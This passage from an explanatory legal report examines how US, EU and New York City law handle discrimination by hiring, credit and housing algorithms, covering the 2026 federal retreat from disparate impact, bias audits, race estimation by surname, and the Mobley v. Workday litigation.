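The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not amend Title VII or bind courts. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims. The state guidance isn't binding either, since by its own terms it creates no new rights or obligations. But the attorneys general can enforce their states' laws, some of which cover disparate impact independently of Title VII.

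However, a worker with a claim about a hiring model can now expect less help from the EEOC. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm article, reports that the agency decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. In June it also adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases. Her objection matters because federal investigators can demand records showing how a model treats thousands of people, which an applicant can seldom discover alone.

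Within weeks of the opinion, the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had allowed some employers to consider race or sex when correcting an actual or likely disparity. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that since 6 July employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. But the EEOC cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Johnson* still stands, as does *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which allowed a company to reserve training places for Black workers. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings may have undermined both.

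The status of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, is less clear. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that on 24 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, a White House office extended approval for their record-keeping requirements to June 2029. OPM, the agency that manages the federal workforce, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a final rule to rescind the Guidelines among the EEOC's plans, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review by October. If the Guidelines are rescinded, employers will lose an official benchmark, but Title VII will still require a claimant to show a disparity, and courts can still use impact ratios and significance tests to measure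 it.

Then, in July, the EEOC proposed to abolish the reports in which employers with at least 100 workers state how many people of each sex and race they employ. According to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026), the agency argued that the requirement is burdensome, is unnecessary for enforcement and might even promote discrimination. The public would lose a 60-year record, but the loss would be smaller for testing a hiring model, because the reports count employees and a selection rate depends on who applied. The applicant records that the Uniform Guidelines call for are much more useful for such testing.

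### Credit, housing and federal funding

How much an agency can change depends on where disparate impact liability comes from. The Justice Department could remove it most completely under Title VI, because the statute doesn't mention disparate impact and, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only the agencies, not private claimants, could enforce the regulations that do. The department published a final rule on 9 December 2025 removing the provisions from its own Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate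 impact rule* (2026) says that it will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. A federally funded university that uses a model to select students therefore faces less risk of enforcement by these agencies if its results are unequal.

Housing is different, because in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. In January, the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed abolishing its disparate-impact regulations, which set out how each side has to prove its case. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would then decide, without guidance from the department, when such claims succeed. The proposal was not yet final in late April. Even if HUD adopts it, a tenant rejected by a screening model could still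 sue under the Act.

Lending is the most uncertain field. Since 1977 Regulation B had said that Congress intended an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that statement in a rule that took effect on 21 July. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the regulation now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test.

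Two advocacy groups have sued to overturn the Bureau's rule, along with BLDS and SolasAI, companies that have a commercial interest in the case because they help lenders find and reduce bias in their models. The plaintiffs argue that the statute allows disparate impact claims and that the Bureau cannot remove them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the Bureau may well win if the case reaches the Supreme Court, because the statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact. If the Bureau wins, mortgage lenders would still face claims under the Fair Housing Act, but a credit card company might no longer have a federal duty to justify its model's unequal results.

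The Bureau also restricted *special purpose credit programmes*, one of the few areas where American law openly let decision-makers consider race or sex to help a disadvantaged group. These programmes let lenders offer credit to people who would otherwise be unlikely to get it. According to the summary of changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, creditors may no longer define the eligible group by race, colour, national origin or sex. A lender could presumably still use income or location, but if it chose a neighbourhood because most of its residents were Black, it might be accused of using location as a proxy for race.

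### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law

The same argument had already been made against a law written specifically for AI. In 2024 Colorado passed a statute requiring developers and deployers of systems used for consequential decisions to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to challenge it, and the Justice Department argued that the law denied people equal protection.

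Two parts of the 2024 law left it open to that argument. First, it defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, so a company might think it had to adjust its model to bring the results for different groups closer together. The Office of Legal Counsel later objected to the same pressure in Title VII. Second, the law exempted the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An opponent could say that the state was forbidding discrimination against some groups while permitting it in favour of others.

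Colorado had a reasonable answer on impact, because the definition covered only *unlawful* impact, so a company could still justify a disparity where other laws allowed it. The exemption was harder to defend. Encouraging more people to apply takes nothing from anyone if all applicants are then held to the same standards. But many systems decide who sees a job advert or a loan offer, and if the number of viewers is limited, showing it to more people from one group means showing it to fewer from another.

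The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after one postponement. In May, Colorado repealed and replaced it, so companies never had to comply with the duty that the Justice Department was challenging.

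## Duties to test, and who answers for the result

Anti-discrimination law depends heavily on complaints, but someone whom a model has refused seldom knows enough to complain. She may not know that a model scored her. She knows her own *x* and *d*, but not the function, the threshold or what happened to anyone else, and a claim of indirect discrimination requires a comparison with other people. The man whom Svea Ekonomi refused won because the tribunal could see how the score worked, and St George's might have kept its program for years longer if Collier had not happened to walk past the right office.

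A company that considers only cost may decide not to test its model. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance of losing a $2 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, so a $50,000 test would cost more than it could save, even if the model is unlawful. Testing can also make a loss more likely, because a claimant may be able to demand the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York, discusses this temptation as "deliberate ignorance". The incentive to test is even weaker when one company builds the model and another uses it. The developer understands the model, but the deployer deals with the applicants and is the more obvious party to sue.

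Colorado's first AI law would have required companies to take care before anyone complained. The European Union and New York City have enacted similar duties, which remain law.

### The EU's duty to look for bias

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits, and life and health insurance. Car insurance is not among them, so the insurer with the 20-year-old drivers would have no duty under the rules for high-risk uses.

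For the listed uses, Article 10 of the Act governs the data a developer uses to build and test a model. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must examine it for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face lower limits.

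The Act is much less clear about what the developer should look for. It does not define bias, specify whether to compare selection rates, error rates or calibration, or set a permitted gap. Because the Act refers to prohibited discrimination, the developer has to consult the case law, but the Court of Justice has set no threshold either. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. For most of the listed uses, the developer certifies its own compliance without an outside assessor.

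None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the vendor may keep selling copies of them. Among these older systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

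A vendor therefore has a reason to launch a hiring model in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It is also unclear whether retraining an old model on new records counts as a significant change in its design. Retraining can change who gets an interview without changing the program's code. If it does not count as a significant change, the model could stay exempt indefinitely.

Under the 2026 regulation, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law also request documents about a system from the authority that supervises the market, which must obtain them from the developer or deployer if necessary. An applicant with no access to a company's test results might therefore find a public body that can obtain them.

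### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies instead on publicity. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that meets these requirements complies even if it publishes a ratio of 0.30, though other laws may still apply.

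Enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

These figures can't establish that employers widely disobeyed the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same model, the law may require only one of them to audit it, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer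 has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law.

The audits that employers did publish were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. The tools may be that even-handed, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result would be rational for an employer, because the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could be evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

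An honest audit can also miss many disparities. The audits don't cover age or disability, and the reports left out a fifth of the impact ratios because the group made up less than 2 percent of the data, as the city's rules allow. Employers that use the same vendor's model may also pool their data, which can hide a disparity. Suppose two employers each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The first selects 50 from A and 25 from B, and the second selects 20 from A and 40 from B, so each has an impact ratio of 0.50. Together they select 35 percent of A and 32.5 percent of B, a ratio of 0.93. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research that found a similar problem in real tools.

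Later evidence suggests that audits remained rare after the first months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper gives the details in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department waited for complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations,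 including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

Employers largely determine the law's scope for themselves, and better enforcement would not fix that. The law also places its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's code and training data. The EU puts the main duty on the developer, which seems better in this respect.

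### Testing by race when privacy law restricts the data

A company can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing data about racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can test its hiring model by either one if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. To test by ethnicity or disability, it needs a special exception.

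One exception is explicit consent, but applicants may fear that their answers will count against them, and those who consent may not be typical of all applicants. Another exception covers processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. The AI Act originally did so in Article 10(5), but only for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation replaced that paragraph with a broader one in a new Article 4a.

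Under Article 4a, developers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Deployers of those systems, and developers and deployers of other AI systems, may now do the same if the bias could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article expressly creates no duty for these additional developers and deployers to test. The permission has applied since July 2026, about 16 months before the duty to look for bias takes effect.

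The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
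- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions could hinder testing. An employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity may be unable to share it with the vendor, even though only the vendor can change the model. A contractor acting on the employer's instructions might not count as another party, but the article doesn't settle this. A company that deletes the data after correcting a model may also have to collect it again to check whether the correction still works a year later.

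### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask applicants about race, except for mortgages, where federal rules require lenders to collect it. So to test a credit card or car loan model, lenders usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

The method starts with a surname. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of the people who have each common surname, and this gives a first estimate, P(*a* | surname). The lender then updates the estimate using the share of each racial group that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood:

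P(*a* | surname, place) = P(*a* | surname) · P(place | *a*) / Σ P(*b* | surname) · P(place | *b*),

where the sum runs over every group *b*. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two groups, that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75 percent.

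The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. It also works better for some groups than others. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive, but Black and white Americans share a lot of surnames, so estimates for them depend more on address. The method will tend to miss Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods and to classify white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black.

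How much this matters depends on which people are put in the wrong group. Suppose the earlier lender with 1,200 applicants has to guess who belongs to group A and who belongs to group B. In each group, it labels 480 people correctly and 120 wrongly.

| | Approved, labelled A | Approved, labelled B | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone labelled correctly | 460 of 600 | 320 of 600 | 0.70 |
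| Mistakes unrelated to approval | 432 of 600 | 348 of 600 | 0.81 |
| Mistakes related to neighbourhood | 496 of 600 | 284 of 600 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the mislabelled people are typical of their real groups. Mixing the groups makes them look more alike, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths benchmark. In the third row, the mislabelled members of group A live in poorer areas and the mislabelled members of group B live in richer ones. The lender approves only 60 of the 120 from group A but 96 from group B, which makes the disparity look far worse than it is.

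The guesses are 80 percent accurate in both cases, so the lender can't tell from the method's accuracy whether its estimate is too high or too low. To find out, the lender needs to know the actual race of at least some applicants. Mortgage records can provide a check because they often contain both race and surname, but mortgage applicants are not typical of credit card applicants.

A European company probably could not avoid the restrictions on sensitive data by guessing people's traits, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive trait.

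### Explanations and human review

Some laws give refused applicants more information, whether or not they also require a test. Where Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision, the person usually has the right to contest the result and to have a human intervene.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the lender would not know how the score worked.

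*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the company had used and how. Handing over a formula would not meet this duty, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the customer's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

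This kind of explanation resembles the but-for test and could expose direct discrimination, as it did in the Finnish case. It is much less useful for indirect discrimination. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more in annual income, she learns nothing about how the income requirement affects women as a group.

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires notices about automated decisions, provides for human review and splits fault between developers and deployers. The 2024 law it replaced also required notices and a form of appeal, but its central rule was the duty of reasonable care. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems every year, even if no applicant complained.

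Human review is a poor substitute for that duty. The lender's first model refuses 112 people in group B who would have repaid. If a tenth of them ask for a review and the reviewer gets every case right, about 101 still go without a loan. The reviewer also sees one file at a time, so the review may not reveal that the model refuses good borrowers more often in group B than in group A. xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law may have targeted the law's most useful part.

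Splitting fault addresses the problem that a disparity may depend on both the developer and the lender. The developer may supply scores that underrate one group, and the lender may then choose a threshold at which the underrating produces the largest disparity. To divide the blame, someone has to rerun the decisions with a different score or threshold, which requires access to both companies' records.

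### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, raises the same question as *SCHUFA*, but under American employment law. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which sells personnel systems to employers, and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

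Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) contains no findings about what Workday's software did. Judge Rita Lin decided only whether Workday could be liable if Mobley's allegations were true.

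Judge Lin held that Workday could be sued as an agent of the employers that use its tools. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does that job with people or with software. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet would play no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, according to Mobley, recommend some candidates and reject others.

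Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. This is a strong argument, and it closely resembles the one that persuaded the Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*.

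The judge rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not show it intended them. Mobley may bring those claims back if he finds evidence of intent.

The disparate impact claims survived, mostly because of Mobley's own record of rejections. Lin compared his 100 rejections to a case in which one employer turns down 100 qualified applicants like him. This is weak statistical evidence. If 5 percent of applications to such jobs succeed, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 0.6 percent, but if only 2 percent succeed, it is 13 percent. The rejections are also not independent, since they all went to the same person with the same CV, and a weak CV would make a long run of them more likely. But an applicant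 can't demand a vendor's data until his case is under way, so a court that required better statistics at the start would end almost every case of this kind.

### One lawsuit for thousands of applicants

Four other people over 40 joined Mobley with similar allegations of age discrimination. The US age discrimination statute lets people with similar claims sue together in a *collective*, which each person must choose to join. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the claimants to invite others.

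The proposed collective covered people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, but Lin pointed to Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job advert and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday also argued that applicants' qualifications vary and that employers use its features differently. Lin answered that all the claims share one central question, which is whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants.

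This lenient test only let the court send out notices, and it established nothing about discrimination. Workday kept the right to ask Lin to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence. The possible size of the group drew a lot of attention. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, Workday's software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. But one person may have sent hundreds of applications, and the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected applications an AI feature had scored.

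Lin ruled on further claims on 22 June 2026. Workday argued that California's anti-discrimination law can't protect people who live and apply for jobs in other states. She let the California claims proceed because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. If higher courts agree, one state's law could cover a vendor's dealings with applicants across the country. The ruling could also matter if the courts accept the Justice Department's view of disparate impact under Title VII, because a claim under state law doesn't depend on that statute.

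In the same ruling, she refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies all wrongdoing and says, in a statement Sellers quotes, that its technology considers only job qualifications and not protected traits. That would be a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination but not to one about unequal results, since Duke Power's tests didn't consider race either.

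### Workday's case against a group lawsuit

The claimants now also want to represent a *class*, which would normally include everyone who fits its definition without each person having to join. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reported on the request in September. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability.

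Workday filed two replies on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. Workday opposes the classes in one and, in the other, asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The court has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments.

Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. The claimants challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, another that measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third that shows recruiters people who have applied before. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to set them up. Recruiters at each employer then decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to judge separately for each job whether it acted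 as an agent.

This is central to Lin's 2024 decision, which assumed that employers had handed over the task of rejecting people. If recruiters read every application and treat the label as a hint, Workday looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet. If they open only the applications labelled strong or good, the software has in effect rejected the rest, even if a recruiter formally turns them down. Employers probably do both, which helps Workday's argument that the cases differ. The claimants' best reply may be the one Lin accepted in 2025, that a biased label disadvantages older applicants wherever recruiters see it, even if some recruiters pay more attention to it than others.

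Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that any AI feature scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and only people who were treated this way belong to the collective. Applicants can't know whether this happened to them, because the relevant settings and records belong to Workday and its customers. The argument will be more convincing if the claimants had full access to those records and still couldn't show that an AI feature was used on them.

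The claimants have a serious problem with their evidence on age. According to Workday, the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the disparities. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40. The claimants might be able to estimate age from graduation dates, much as lenders estimate race from surnames, but those estimates would contain errors.

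In their statements, the claimants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. Workday takes this as a sign that the features made no difference. But the claimants all joined the lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, and the comparison leaves out younger applicants. If employers interviewed 2 percent of both older and younger applicants without the feature, but 2 percent of older and 4 percent of younger applicants with it, older applicants would notice no change even though the feature had created an impact ratio of 0.50.

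The age claim also faces a legal risk, because two federal appeals courts have held that the age statute allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Those rulings don't bind courts in California, and Lin disagreed with them in her 2024 order, but a higher court could side with them. The Justice Department's constitutional objection to disparate impact does not extend to age, so in that respect the age claim is safer than the race claim.

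Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective and refuses to certify the classes, the applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford an expert to test a vendor's model over a single lost job.
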